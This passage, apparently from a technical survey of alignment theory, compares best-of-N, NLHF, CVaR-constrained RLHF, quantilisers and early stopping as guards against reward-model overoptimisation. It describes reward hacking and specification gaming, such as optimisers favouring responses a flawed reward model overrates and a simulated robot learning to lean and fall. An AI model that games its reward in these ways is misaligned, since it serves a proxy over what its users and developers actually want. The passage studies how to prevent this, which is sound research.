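In the earlier example, responses A, B and C are worth 10, 8 and 0, and the reference policy returns C once in a thousand tries and otherwise returns A or B with equal probability. The policy "always A" has a win rate of 75% against this reference, "always B" 25% and "always C" 0.05%. Relative to "always A", the win-rate regret is 0.5 for B and 0.75 for C, while the ordinary regrets are 2 and 10. Win-rate regret therefore makes B look two-thirds as bad as C, instead of one-fifth. The win rates would stay the same even if C's true reward fell to minus a million.

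Win rate and expected reward differ most clearly when a valuable response is rare. Suppose the reference policy returns a response worth 1,000,000 once in a million tries, and all other responses are worth 0. The reference policy's expected reward is then 1. A policy that never returns that response has an expected reward of 0, but its win rate against the reference policy is still 49.99995%, counting ties as half a win. A response that appears in one comparison in a million can change the win rate by at most one millionth, however valuable it is.

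### Best-of-N, judged by expected reward

The choice of measure can reverse a verdict on a method. Best-of-N, which returns the highest-scoring of N samples, is the clearest case.

Best-of-N can raise the probability of any response at most N-fold, so N limits how far the method moves from the reference policy. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) cites an upper limit of log N − 1 + 1/N on its KL divergence from that policy, which is about 5.9 for N = 1,000. In the earlier example, the reference policy returns a useless response once in a million tries, and the reward model scores that response highest. Best-of-1,000 returns it about 0.1% of the time, and best-of-a-million returns it 63% of the time.

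Huang and colleagues measured regret in expected true reward, and the reward model's quality by the root-mean-square error ε. For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, they proved that

Regret ≤ C(π*)/N + ε√N

The first term accounts for the risk that none of the N samples is as good as what the comparator would return, and it shrinks as N grows. The second term is the earlier coverage bound, since best-of-N's coverage coefficient is at most N.

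If C(π*) is a small constant and ε is 0.001, both terms are around 0.01 when N is 100, and any other N makes one of them larger. The best achievable regret is around 0.001. In general, the regret of a well-tuned best-of-N shrinks as ε^(2/3), while the best achievable regret shrinks as ε. Huang and colleagues prove that for every N there is a problem on which best-of-N does this badly, so the gap isn't due to a weakness in their analysis. It arises because raising N finds more of the rare responses that are truly good, but also more of those that the reward model overrates.

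Best-of-N matches the optimal rate if the comparator gives each response at most a modest multiple of its probability under the reference policy. This condition is stricter than a small C(π*), which limits that multiple only on average.

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, uses separate parameters for the two jobs. It multiplies the reference probability of each response by (r̂ − λ)/β, or by zero if the score is below the threshold λ, and sets λ so that the probabilities add up to one. This is the exact solution when a χ² penalty of weight β replaces the KL penalty. It is also the linear weighting that Hsu and colleagues favour when top scores are common. In practice the algorithm estimates λ from N samples, then draws more responses and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight. With the right β, its regret matches the best possible rate, and the guarantee still holds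 as N increases further. But it needs more samples, roughly 1,000 responses instead of 100 when ε is 0.001.

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on tasks including GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. As N grew, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell, while InferenceTimePessimism's accuracy didn't fall. Sriraman and Block point out, however, that in those experiments best-of-N with a well-chosen N was usually more accurate or needed fewer samples.

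Aminian and colleagues study soft best-of-N, which also draws N responses but chooses one at random, with probabilities that rise exponentially with the learned reward. They find that this smoothing reduces overoptimisation, especially when the reward model is poor.

### Best-of-N, judged by win rate

Sriraman and Block changed both the loss and the measure of reward-model quality. They measure quality by pairwise error, the chance that the learned and true rewards disagree about which of two reference responses is better. A tie under only one of the rewards counts as half a disagreement. They prefer pairwise error to squared error partly because reward models learn from comparisons, and also because rescaling the learned reward changes the squared error but not which response best-of-N returns.

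Let ε now stand for the pairwise error. For any number M, let E_M be the part of the comparator's probability that exceeds M times the reference policy's, added up over all responses. If the comparator never raises a probability more than M-fold, E_M is zero. Up to a constant factor, their proof shows that

Win-rate regret of best-of-N ≤ (M + N) · ε + E_M + e^(−N/M)

Suppose ε is 0.0001 and the comparator raises no probability more than 20-fold. With M = 20 and N = 184, the right-hand side is about 0.02. In some cases, every method provably has a win-rate regret of at least about M · ε + E_M, for whichever M makes this smallest. The two bounds differ only by a logarithmic factor, so well-tuned best-of-N is close to optimal.

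A large N is still dangerous because win rate hides a bad response only when it is rare, and optimisation can make it common. In the one-in-a-million example, the learned and true rewards disagree only when exactly one of two responses is the useless one, so the pairwise error is two in a million. Best-of-1,000 has a win-rate regret of about 0.0005, but best-of-a-million returns the useless response 63% of the time and has a win-rate regret of about 0.32.

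Sriraman and Block's remedy is to keep the top 1/M of the N samples and return one of them at random. If N is a million and M is 100, the algorithm picks from the top 10,000 and returns the useless response only about once in 10,000 tries. Increasing N no longer hurts, because no response's probability can grow much more than M-fold. Someone still has to choose M. Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-N to remain dominant where nobody needs this protection.

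They also prove that for any factor, there is a problem on which InferenceTimePessimism's χ²-penalised policy, even with the best β, has a win-rate regret that many times larger than the top-1/M rule has with the best M. This is presumably because χ² weighting uses the sizes of the scores, which a low pairwise error does not constrain.

### Why the two results are compatible

Huang and colleagues proved that best-of-N is suboptimal when the loss is based on expected reward, and Sriraman and Block proved that it is optimal up to a logarithm when the loss is based on win rate. These results are compatible because the first proof relies on responses that are rare under the reference policy but account for much of the expected reward, and such responses barely affect the win rate.

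The theorems also make different assumptions. A learned reward equal to 100 times the true one has zero pairwise error but a huge squared error. Conversely, suppose the reference policy returns one excellent response half the time and otherwise returns one of many poor responses that are almost equally bad. Tiny errors can scramble the order of the poor responses, so the squared error is near zero but the pairwise error is at least 1/16. A small pairwise error therefore can't guarantee a small regret in expected reward.

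When rewards are binary, expected reward and win rate coincide up to a constant factor, and both papers find well-tuned best-of-N optimal.

Sriraman and Block's suggestion that the suboptimality is an artefact of Huang and colleagues' assumptions seems too strong. Win rate ignores intensity of preference. Someone who asks about a drug dose cares a great deal whether the worse of two answers is clumsy or fatal, but win rate counts either as one loss. The intensity here is surely real, even if comparisons measure it badly. A stronger point in Sriraman and Block's favour is that a guarantee based on squared error requires accurate numbers, and developers who have only comparisons get those numbers from an assumed curve.

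### Disagreement and the Borda count

Win-rate regret, as Sriraman and Block define it, still needs a true ordering of responses, which users who disagree may not supply. Suppose a third of users rank three responses P, Q, R, a third rank them Q, R, P, and a third rank them R, P, Q. Two-thirds of users then prefer P to Q, two-thirds prefer Q to R, and two-thirds prefer R to P. Each user is consistent, but the majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle, which no reward function can reproduce. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) treats the Bradley–Terry model's failure to capture such preferences as a critical limitation of RLHF.

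Developers who pool users' judgements and fit a single reward are in effect using a voting rule. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that, with unlimited data and a separate reward for each response, the fitted rewards rank responses by their Borda scores. A response's Borda score is the chance that a random user prefers it to a random response from the comparison data. The two rankings match because the best Bradley–Terry fit makes each response's predicted average win rate equal its actual one, and the predicted rate rises with the reward.

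Borda tends to favour broadly acceptable responses over divisive ones, but it is sensitive to near-copies, which language models often produce. Suppose 60% of users prefer P to Q, and everyone always chooses the response they prefer. P gets the higher reward. Now add Q′, a paraphrase of Q that everyone finds very slightly worse. P wins 60% of its comparisons against both Q and Q′. Q wins 40% against P and 100% against Q′, an average of 70%, so the learned reward now ranks Q first. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses in crowded regions, but it requires deciding when two responses count as close.

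Another problem is that real reward models can't score each response independently. If the reward has to be a weighted sum of fixed features, the fitted reward can rank one response above another even when every user prefers the second. This happens when misranking the pair allows a better fit on comparisons that affect the total error more. Every standard voting rule would rank the pair as the users do.

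### Distortion

A natural goal for a system with many users is high average utility, but pooled comparisons can't always identify the response that provides it. Suppose a user who values one response at 1 and another at 0 chooses the better one 99% of the time. If every user values P above Q by about 0.23, P wins 74.5% of comparisons. If half the users value P above Q by 1 and the rest are indifferent, P still wins 74.5%, but the average difference is 0.5.

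Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much this can cost. They adapt a concept from voting theory:

Distortion = (best achievable average utility) / (average utility obtained)

A method's distortion is the largest value of this ratio over all populations of users, in the limit of unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 1 is perfect.

Because distortion is a ratio, it can differ greatly from regret, which is a difference. Obtaining 0.01 when 0.02 was achievable gives a distortion of 2 and a regret of 0.01. Obtaining 0.5 when 1 was achievable gives the same distortion, but a regret of 0.5. The ratio also depends on where zero lies. If we add 1 to every utility, the distortion in the first example falls from 2 to about 1.01, while the regret stays at 0.01. Comparisons don't determine this constant, so Gölz and colleagues have to fix the scale by assuming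 that every utility lies between 0 and 1.

In their model, each user has a utility u for each response and chooses x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). Here β is the Bradley–Terry temperature parameter, not the weight of a KL penalty, and a larger β means that choices follow utility more reliably. If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

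They abbreviate this to (½ + o(1))β, where o(1) approaches zero as β grows. For three values of β, the table gives the limit and their upper bound for RLHF without a KL constraint, which is the square of the limit.

| β | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for unconstrained RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
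| 4.6 | 99% | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

More reliable users make the guarantee worse, because occasionally choosing the worse response reveals a little about how strongly a user prefers the better one, while never doing so reveals only the order. The classical theory of distortion assumes users who never choose the worse response. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) notes that, without further assumptions, no deterministic voting rule has bounded distortion, and that with many voters the best randomised rule picks a winner uniformly at random. The paper obtains better bounds by assuming that utilities are linear in a fixed number of features. These bounds depend on the number of features instead of the number of candidates, so adding duplicate candidates doesn't weaken them.

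### A population that hides its best response

Gölz and colleagues prove their lower limit with a population whose pairwise choices don't reveal the best response. Let β be 4.6. Suppose 2.3% of users value one special response at 1 and all others at 0. The other 97.7% value it at 0 and every other response at 0.01. The first group chooses the special response 99% of the time, and the second chooses it slightly less than half the time. These effects cancel, so users split 50–50 on every pair of responses.

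The special response has an average utility of 0.023, which is 2.34 times the 0.0098 of each other response. But the comparisons look like coin tosses whichever response is special, so with many responses no method can do better than guessing.

In this population, the regret from choosing the wrong response is only 0.013. The regret can be much larger if the majority cares more. Suppose 40% of users value the special response at 1, and the other 60% value every other response at 0.35. The comparisons again split 50–50, and choosing the wrong response lowers average utility by about 0.2, although the distortion falls to 1.9. So a method with the lowest possible distortion doesn't necessarily have the lowest worst-case regret.

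### Nash Learning from Human Feedback

Nash Learning from Human Feedback (NLHF) trains a model to predict which of two responses people prefer, instead of fitting a reward function. It then looks for the policy with the highest chance of being preferred to its strongest rival. The solution is a Nash equilibrium of a game between two policies, where neither side can gain by changing its policy alone. For the cycle of P, Q and R, the equilibrium policy returns each response a third of the time. If one response beats each of the others by a majority, the equilibrium policy always returns it. Without a limit on distance from the reference policy, NLHF matches a voting rule called maximal lotteries, as *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) observes.

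Gölz and colleagues prove that NLHF achieves exactly the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee. The proof is short. Because the game treats both sides alike, the equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against every permitted rival, including the permitted policy π* with the highest average utility. The logistic curve is steepest at zero, with a slope of β/4, and rises by σ(β) − ½ as the utility difference goes from 0 to 1. From this they derive, for any policy π,

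P(π preferred to π*) − ½ ≤ (β/4) · U(π) − (σ(β) − ½) · U(π*)

where U is average utility. For the NLHF policy the left side is at least zero, so U(π*)/U(π) is at most (β/4)/(σ(β) − ½). At β = 4.6 this is 1.15/0.49, or 2.34.

The argument works for any reference policy and any limit on KL divergence, if the limit also applies to π*. The choice of pairs to compare doesn't matter either, as long as every pair has some chance of appearing. Gölz and colleagues call 2.34 quite reasonable for a worst case, though it still allows a loss of up to 57% of the best achievable average utility. The theorem applies to the exact equilibrium, and Halpern and colleagues note that open-ended training, in which a policy competes against its own earlier versions, only approaches one.

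### How a KL constraint can mislead RLHF

With a KL constraint, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially in β. Direct Preference Optimization has the same distortion because the two methods are equivalent in this model. Gölz and colleagues use an example with three responses, here called D, E and F. Nearly all users value F at 1, D at 1/β and E at 0. A tiny minority values E at 1 and the other two at 0.

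Suppose almost all the comparisons are of D or E against F, and both usually lose. The majority prefers F to D so consistently that D very rarely wins, and a few minority votes for E are enough to give it a better record than D. The fitted reward therefore ranks E above D. This would do no harm if the policy could return F, which has the highest reward and the highest average utility. But suppose the reference policy returns D and E equally often and F almost never. The KL constraint then mostly limits the choice to D and E, and the policy returns E.

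At β = 10, a minority of one user in 5,000 is enough to cause the mistake. The average utility is 0.1 for D and 0.0002 for E, so the distortion is about 500. At β = 4.6, the minority has to be around 4%, and the distortion is about 5. NLHF avoids the mistake because it compares D and E directly, and most users prefer D.

If developers can also choose which responses to pair, instead of drawing the two independently, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit at any β. Gölz and colleagues apply this to Chatbot Arena, a public ranking that fits one Bradley–Terry model to many users' votes and shows them new and highly ranked models more often.

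These are worst cases, and the exponential one needs a severe mismatch between the comparison data and the reference policy. At β = 10, F has to appear in the comparison data more than 20,000 times as often as D or E, even though the reference policy almost never returns it. In ordinary RLHF, the compared responses usually come from the reference policy or something close to it. Gölz and colleagues don't know how bad RLHF can be when the two distributions match, only that the distortion can be about β, twice the optimum.

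*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, addresses this mismatch by studying RLHF with reward clipping, which keeps learned rewards within a fixed range. Haghtalab co-authored both papers, but the later one is much more favorable to RLHF, describing it in the subtitle as "a decent utilitarian aligner". The exponential result is therefore good evidence that comparison data should resemble the responses a policy can give, but it gives little reason to think that RLHF usually serves its users badly.

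### Who gets the utility

Average utility reflects how strongly users prefer a response but not how the benefit is distributed among them. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the users and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but Nash welfare, which multiplies utilities instead of adding them, favours the first.

A developer who wanted to favour average user welfare would need data other than a single comparison per user. With one comparison each, a population in which everyone is indifferent looks the same as one split evenly between strong opposing preferences, because each response wins half the time in both. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per user can be enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences, under some conditions on its structure. Asking users to choose the best of three responses can also work.

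When a rule depends on which users want what, users may have a reason to misreport their preferences. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules that remove this incentive. Its main example is random dictatorship, which picks one user at random and follows that user's preferences.

Another approach is to let the policy depend on the user. If half the users value P at 1 and Q at 0, and the other half the reverse, any policy that treats all users alike has an average utility of 0.5, while one that distinguishes the two halves can achieve 1. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends NLHF to groups that the developer names in advance. Its algorithm learns one policy that takes a user's group memberships into account. This policy achieves the optimal distortion bound for every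 group at once, even when groups overlap, with distortion measured against the best single policy for each group. If a group's members share a favourite response that the KL limit allows, the group's distortion approaches 1.

Adding more groups requires little extra data, but small groups require a lot. To reach the same accuracy, a group with 1% of users needs ten times as many comparisons in total as one with 10%.

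Brodkey and colleagues tested the algorithm on people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person for training and used held-out ratings to measure utility. The distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary NLHF. However, rating four coffees is very different from judging open-ended conversation, and the simulated choices fit the theory's assumptions by construction. The guarantee also covers only groups that someone has specified, so a minority left unspecified can still do badly.

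## Rare disasters, constraints and improvement over a baseline

Expected reward, win rate and average user welfare are averages, so they can hide rare disasters. Suppose a steady policy loses 0.001 on every prompt, while a risky policy loses 1,000 on one prompt in a million and nothing on the rest. Both have a regret of 0.001. On a service that answers ten million prompts a day, the risky policy would cause about ten disasters daily, while the steady policy would cause none.

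### Can the reward price the disaster?

Defenders of expected regret can reasonably reply that if the true reward is correct, a loss of 1,000 is a million times as bad as a loss of 0.001, so neither policy is better. Anyone who would rather release the policy with the steady small loss must think the disaster is worse than 1,000, and should increase that number rather than change the formula. Caution about money can be handled the same way. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that most people would take a certain $900,000 over a 50% chance of $2,000,000, partly because $2,000,000 is less than twice as good. A reward that measures benefit instead of dollars already includes this caution.

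But the reply depends on somebody knowing the size of the loss, and no feasible number of comparisons could distinguish a loss of 1,000 from a loss of 10,000. If the true loss is 10,000, the risky policy's regret is ten times the steady policy's.

The one-step model of a chatbot also can't account for irreversible losses, because it treats every prompt as a fresh start. Suppose each good response is worth 1 and the disaster ends the service permanently. Over ten million prompts, the steady policy earns 9.99 million, while the risky policy earns only about 1 million on average, because the disaster usually comes long before the end. A Markov decision process can represent the shutdown as a state that the system never leaves, so a policy's value reflects the future reward lost.

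Sometimes the objective includes a limit that must be met, rather than only a sum to maximize. A hospital might have to keep its assistant's rate of disclosing patient records below one in 100,000, however helpful the assistant is otherwise. Trading helpfulness against disclosures at a fixed rate can't express that rule.

### Thresholds, tails and limits

One alternative is to limit the probability that the loss L on a random prompt exceeds a harm threshold t:

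P(L > t) ≤ δ

This requires judging which outcomes count as disasters, but not how bad each one is. The drawback is that a loss just above t counts the same as a loss of a billion.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) does take size into account. It is the mean of the worst fraction α of outcomes. For a random reward Z,

CVaR_α(Z) = max over η of { η − (1/α) · E[max(η − Z, 0)] }

The best η is the cut-off for the worst fraction α, known as the value at risk, an older measure from finance. The formula starts from this cut-off and subtracts the tail's average shortfall below it. At α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary average, and as α shrinks it approaches the worst case.

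| Measure of loss | Steady policy | Risky policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Probability of a loss above 1 | 0 | 0.000001 |
| Value at risk, worst 1% | 0.001 | 0 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| CVaR, worst one in a million | 0.001 | 1,000 |

The risky policy scores better on value at risk here, because the disaster is too rare to affect the cut-off. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, prefer CVaR partly for this reason. They add that optimising a policy for value at risk under an uncertain reward is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general.

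Choosing a policy by CVaR can sacrifice a lot of average value. If the steady policy lost 0.01 on every prompt, its regret would be ten times the risky policy's, but the steady policy would still have the better CVaR over the worst 1%.

Constrained optimisation keeps the average reward as the objective but puts a limit τ on a separate expected cost:

maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ τ

A common method trains on the reward minus λ times the cost, raising λ when the cost is above the limit and lowering it when the cost is below. λ still sets how much reward is needed to offset a unit of cost, but the limit determines its value, so nobody has to guess it. A policy that meets the constraint forgoes any reward it could get only by exceeding the limit.

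Limiting the average cost brings back the original problem, because the steady and risky policies satisfy exactly the same limits. *Tilted Quantile Gradient Updates for Quantile-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows this in simulated environments with a cost limit of 15 per episode. Under an algorithm that constrained the average, the 90% quantile of cost was well above 15, so more than a tenth of episodes exceeded the limit. Methods that constrained the quantile kept it near 15.

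### Tail risk in language models

Safe RLHF (2023) applies constrained optimisation to chatbots. It fits a reward model to judgements of helpfulness and a cost model to judgements of harm, then limits the average cost. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) want to control the whole distribution of costs. Ideally, the new policy's cost would be no higher than the reference policy's at any quantile, a condition called first-order stochastic dominance. Such a policy would do at least as well on average cost, CVaR and any other weighted average of the quantiles.

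Their training uses a weaker condition. It adds up the gaps at the quantiles where the new policy has a lower cost, and requires the total to reach a target, which was 10 in their experiments. Quantiles where the new policy has a higher cost don't count against it. If the reference policy's cost is always 0, a policy whose cost is −20 half the time and 15 the other half would pass, even though half its responses are much worse than the reference policy's. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee requires the gaps where the new policy's cost is higher to vanish, and say they typically do as training converges. Developers can also give more weight to the high-cost quantiles. With CVaR weights, only gaps in the high-cost tail count.

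In a test on a model with 3 billion parameters, the cost model rated 55% of responses safe before this stage of training, 93% after Safe RLHF and 97% after the version with CVaR weights. That version had lower tail costs than Safe RLHF but a higher average cost, and the reward model rated its responses less helpful. Because the same cost model guided the training, an outside check is more informative. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial requests, GPT-4o-mini judged the CVaR version less harmful than Safe RLHF in 29% of comparisons and more harmful in 25%, with the rest tied. These figures varied by about 7 points across three training runs, so this is weak evidence of an improvement.

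*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) optimises CVaR itself and lets the user choose α after training. A single model takes α as an input and adjusts a small set of its parameters to suit it. Its results were close to those of models trained separately for each α.

Among the separately trained models, focusing on the tail sometimes lowered the broader average. One task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone, scored from 0 to 1. A model trained on its worst 10% of responses averaged 0.66 over the worst 20% and 0.79 over the worst 80%. A model trained on its worst 90% averaged 0.29 and 0.89. Focusing on the tail therefore raised the first average by 0.37 and lowered the second by 0.10, though results varied a lot between runs. On a task about avoiding harmful responses, training on the worst 10% gave better scores on both measures. These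 models had only 70 million parameters, and the scores didn't measure helpfulness.

The result also depends on which tail a method uses. Liu and colleagues compute CVaR over the possible responses to each prompt, then average over prompts. If the risky policy always gives the same disastrous answer to its one bad prompt in a million, this average is −0.001, the same as for the steady policy. Chittepu and colleagues pool prompts and responses, so their tail includes the disaster in principle, but a training sample would rarely contain it.

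Both methods also rely on learned scores. Focusing on the tail guards against bad outcomes only if the model gives them low scores. The useless response that a reward model scored at 1.1, above every good one, would be at the top of the distribution, not in the bad tail.

### Tail risk over an unknown reward

Brown and colleagues instead apply CVaR to uncertainty about the reward function. They start with a probability distribution over possible rewards, obtained from prior knowledge or from demonstrations. A policy then has one value, J_R(π), for each possible reward R, and their method maximises

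λ · E[J_R(π)] + (1 − λ) · CVaR[J_R(π)]

This rule is ordinary expected value when λ = 1 and counts only the tail when λ = 0. If the tail then shrinks to the single worst reward, the rule becomes maximin value. A linear program finds the best policy, and Brown and colleagues could solve problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop.

One of Brown and colleagues' examples is a factory that must decide when to replace machine parts. Doing nothing costs little on average but might be very expensive, especially for old machines. They sampled 2,000 possible reward functions and defined the tail as the worst 1%. The policy never replaces parts when λ = 1, while at λ = 0 it always replaces them in the oldest of four stages and sometimes in the two stages before that. Intermediate values of λ lowered expected value a little and made the tail much better.

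This method protects against a mistaken reward if the distribution gives enough weight to rewards like the true one. It doesn't distinguish the steady policy from the risky one when the reward is known, because J_R(π) is already an average over outcomes.

Their other version replaces J_R(π) with J_R(π) − J_R(π_E), where π_E is the demonstrator's policy. This is the negative of regret relative to the demonstrator, and it can lead to different choices. Suppose a demonstrator walks around a red patch of floor, crossing six white cells, when a shortcut crosses two white cells and one red. If the penalty is 10 for a white cell and 12 for a red one, the long route totals 60 and the shortcut 32. If the penalties are 1 and 20, the long route totals 6 and the shortcut 22. Someone minimizing the worst-case total takes the shortcut. But the shortcut's total could be 16 higher than the demonstrator's,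 while the long route's always matches it, so someone minimizing worst-case regret walks around. Brown and colleagues found the same pattern in a small grid, where the value-based policy cut through a red cell and the regret-based one avoided red when λ was small.

Minimising regret against a demonstrator differs from imitating it. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) explains that the resulting policy stays close to the demonstrator where the reward is very uncertain, but departs from it where some states are clearly good or bad. A policy can have no regret against a mediocre demonstrator and still be far from the best available policy.

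### Sampling from a trusted distribution

A trusted baseline can also support a guarantee without probabilities over rewards. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantiliser. It ranks the actions in a trusted distribution D, such as the actions a person might take, by learned reward and samples at random from the best fraction q.

This makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as under D. For any cost that is never negative, the expected cost therefore satisfies

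E_Q[cost] = Σ Q(a) · cost(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a) · cost(a) = (1/q) · E_D[cost]

where Q is the quantiliser's distribution. With q = 0.01, the expected cost is at most 100 times the baseline's. Nobody needs to know what the cost is, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the idea, reports that no other strategy offers a better guarantee of this kind. Sriraman and Block's rule of keeping the top 1/M of sampled responses is a version of the same idea.

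The bound's usefulness depends on the baseline. If people cause a loss of 1,000 once in 100 million actions, the quantiliser's expected loss is at most 0.001. If they cause that loss once in every thousand actions, the bound is 100, which is a weak guarantee.

A quantiliser also rarely takes excellent actions that are rare under D. If the best action has a probability of one in a million under D, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 takes it with a probability of at most one in 10,000. Its regret against the best action can therefore be almost as large as the baseline's.

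*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines when the guarantee holds. It splits the true reward into a stated part, which the system knows, and an unstated part, whose average under the demonstrations is at least −k. If the unstated part can only reduce the true reward, a quantiliser's average true reward is at least its average stated reward minus k/q.

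If the unstated part can be any positive or negative number, only exact imitation has a guarantee, and a quantiliser has none. For example, half of a demonstrator's actions might have an unstated value of 1,000 and the other half −1,000. The average is zero, so the demonstrations look safe, but a quantiliser with q = 0.5 might select only the harmful half. Carey shows that if unstated harm is limited but unstated benefit is not, either full optimisation or pure imitation has the best guarantee, not a mixture of the two.

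MIRI also notes that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games. Choosing from the top half of actions at each of 20 steps can make a particular sequence about a million times as likely as under the baseline. Choosing from the top half of whole sequences limits that factor to 2, but the trusted baseline distribution has to cover whole tasks.

Carey tested quantilisers on three simple games with deliberately flawed rewards. In one, a simulated hopping robot was rewarded for how far it leaned forward, and the optimiser learned to lean and fall over. The quantilisers beat full optimisation in all three games. The quantiliser with q = 0.01 did much better than imitation at hopping, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games. One of those was pinball, the only game where the theoretical guarantee applied. The guarantee covers an exact quantiliser, whereas Carey's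 were neural networks trained on a few hundred to a few thousand demonstrations.

### Stopping before the true reward can fall

The early-stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues also guarantees that a policy is no worse than its starting point, but it requires a limit θ on the angle between the learned and true rewards. Each training step changes how often the policy takes each action in each state, and so moves its occupancy measure in some direction. If that direction is at an angle φ to the learned reward, it is at most φ + θ from the true reward. The true reward can fall only if this total exceeds 90 degrees. The rule therefore stops before the first step for which

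(gain in learned reward) / (distance moved) < sin(θ) · (length of the learned reward)

The left side is the length of the learned reward times cos(φ), and cos(φ) is less than sin(θ) exactly when the two angles add up to more than 90 degrees. (The length leaves out any part of the reward that no policy can affect.)

In one example, responses A, B and C have true rewards of 10, 8 and 0 and learned rewards of 30, 5 and −20. The angle between the two reward functions is about 19 degrees. Starting from equal probabilities, steepest ascent first moves probability from C to A, in the same direction as the learned reward, until the policy returns A two-thirds of the time and B one-third. It then moves probability from B to A, at an angle of 60 degrees to the learned reward. Adding the 19 degrees between the reward functions gives 79, which is below the limit of 90, so training continues until the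 policy always returns A and the regret is zero. If the developer knows only that the reward functions are at most 40 degrees apart, the sum is 100 and training stops with a regret of 0.67, because some reward function within 40 degrees of the learned one prefers B to A.

Karwowski and colleagues prove that this stopping point has the best worst-case value of any policy on the training path, provided that the gain per unit of distance keeps falling. In their small simulated environments, the rule prevented every fall in true reward, but it also lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The loss tended to be smaller when θ was small. They describe the method as most suitable when avoiding a fall is essential.

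The paper also derives an upper bound on regret against the best policy, but the bound can be very loose. If we scale both rewards to length 1, the policy that stopped at two-thirds A has a regret of 0.09, while the bound is 0.97 and the largest possible regret is 1.34.

Finding the angle θ is the harder problem. If the reward model scores C at 11 instead of 0 and is otherwise correct, θ is about 128 degrees and no step is safe. A developer who judged that model by its accuracy on the reference policy's responses would probably assume a much smaller angle, and the guarantee would then not apply.

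### Objectives that no single reward expresses

Some objectives don't correspond to any single Markov reward, which depends on the current state and action but not on what happened earlier. Skalse and Abate ask when such a reward can rank all policies in the same order as another objective. For objectives that combine several rewards, they prove that this is possible only if the objective is a weighted sum of those rewards. Apart from degenerate cases, a single Markov reward therefore can't express maximising one reward subject to a limit on another, maximising the lowest of several rewards, or giving one reward absolute priority.

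Suppose an assistant can either refuse, which has no benefit or harm, or help, which has a benefit of 1 and a harm of 1. If the average harm must not exceed 0.1, the best policy helps 10% of the time. Under any single reward, the average reward changes at a constant rate as the assistant helps more often, so the best policy is to always help or never help, unless all policies tie. They tie when the reward is the benefit minus the harm, but then helping 10% of the time is no better than helping at any other rate.

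Risk aversion has a similar problem in tasks with many steps. One might prefer a reliable total of 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0, and try to express this by applying a concave function, such as a logarithm, to the total reward. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward can express the resulting preferences when the discount factor is at least 0.5. Whether a gamble is worth taking may depend on how much reward the agent has already collected, which a Markov reward does not depend on. Their theorem covers every conceivable sequence of states and actions, and they note that there are exceptions if one considers only the sequences possible in a particular environment.

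The one-step chatbot is such an exception, because a concave function of the one reward it receives is just another reward. Even there, no reward function can express CVaR. Suppose response A always earns 5 and response B always earns 10. The average over the worst half of outcomes is 5 for every policy that returns A at least half the time. Under a reward function that scores B above A, each increase in B's probability would raise the expected reward.

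An instruction such as "always be able to return to the starting state" depends on what the agent could do as well as what it does. Skalse and Abate show that an ordinary reward can express this instruction in any one environment, but no single ordinary reward can express it in all of them. A developer would therefore have to work out in advance which states allow a return, which is a serious limitation when trying to avoid irreversible harm in unfamiliar environments.

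Regret can still make sense for many of these objectives. If F scores policies by any numerical objective, F can replace J in the definition of regret, and the comparator becomes the policy that scores best under F. Liu and colleagues bound this kind of regret for CVaR. If their model is within ε of the best achievable CVaR at every level of α used in training, it is within ε + 2Lh at any level in between. Here h is the largest gap between neighbouring training levels, and the constant L limits how fast CVaR can change with α.

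Evaluating a policy under a constraint requires measuring both the reward it loses relative to the best policy within the limit and the amount by which it exceeds the limit. In the example of the assistant that may help only 10% of the time, a policy that helps half the time exceeds the limit by 0.4. Its reward regret is −0.4, so by that measure alone it would look better than the best policy within the limit.

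Skalse and Abate leave open how much regret a developer might incur by approximating such objectives with a single reward, but it can be as large as possible. Suppose policy X earns 1 under one reward and 0 under another, and policy Y earns the reverse. Choosing between them at random, with equal odds, earns an average of 0.5 under both, the highest possible minimum. If the two rewards are weighted equally, X, Y and every mixture of them tie, so training might return X, whose minimum is 0. With any other positive weights, only X or only Y is optimal, and the minimum is still 0. A strong KL penalty towards a reference policy that chooses X and Y equally often would keep the policy near the even mixture, so a useful bound may have to depend on how strongly training optimises the combined reward.

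## Experiments in which the true reward is known

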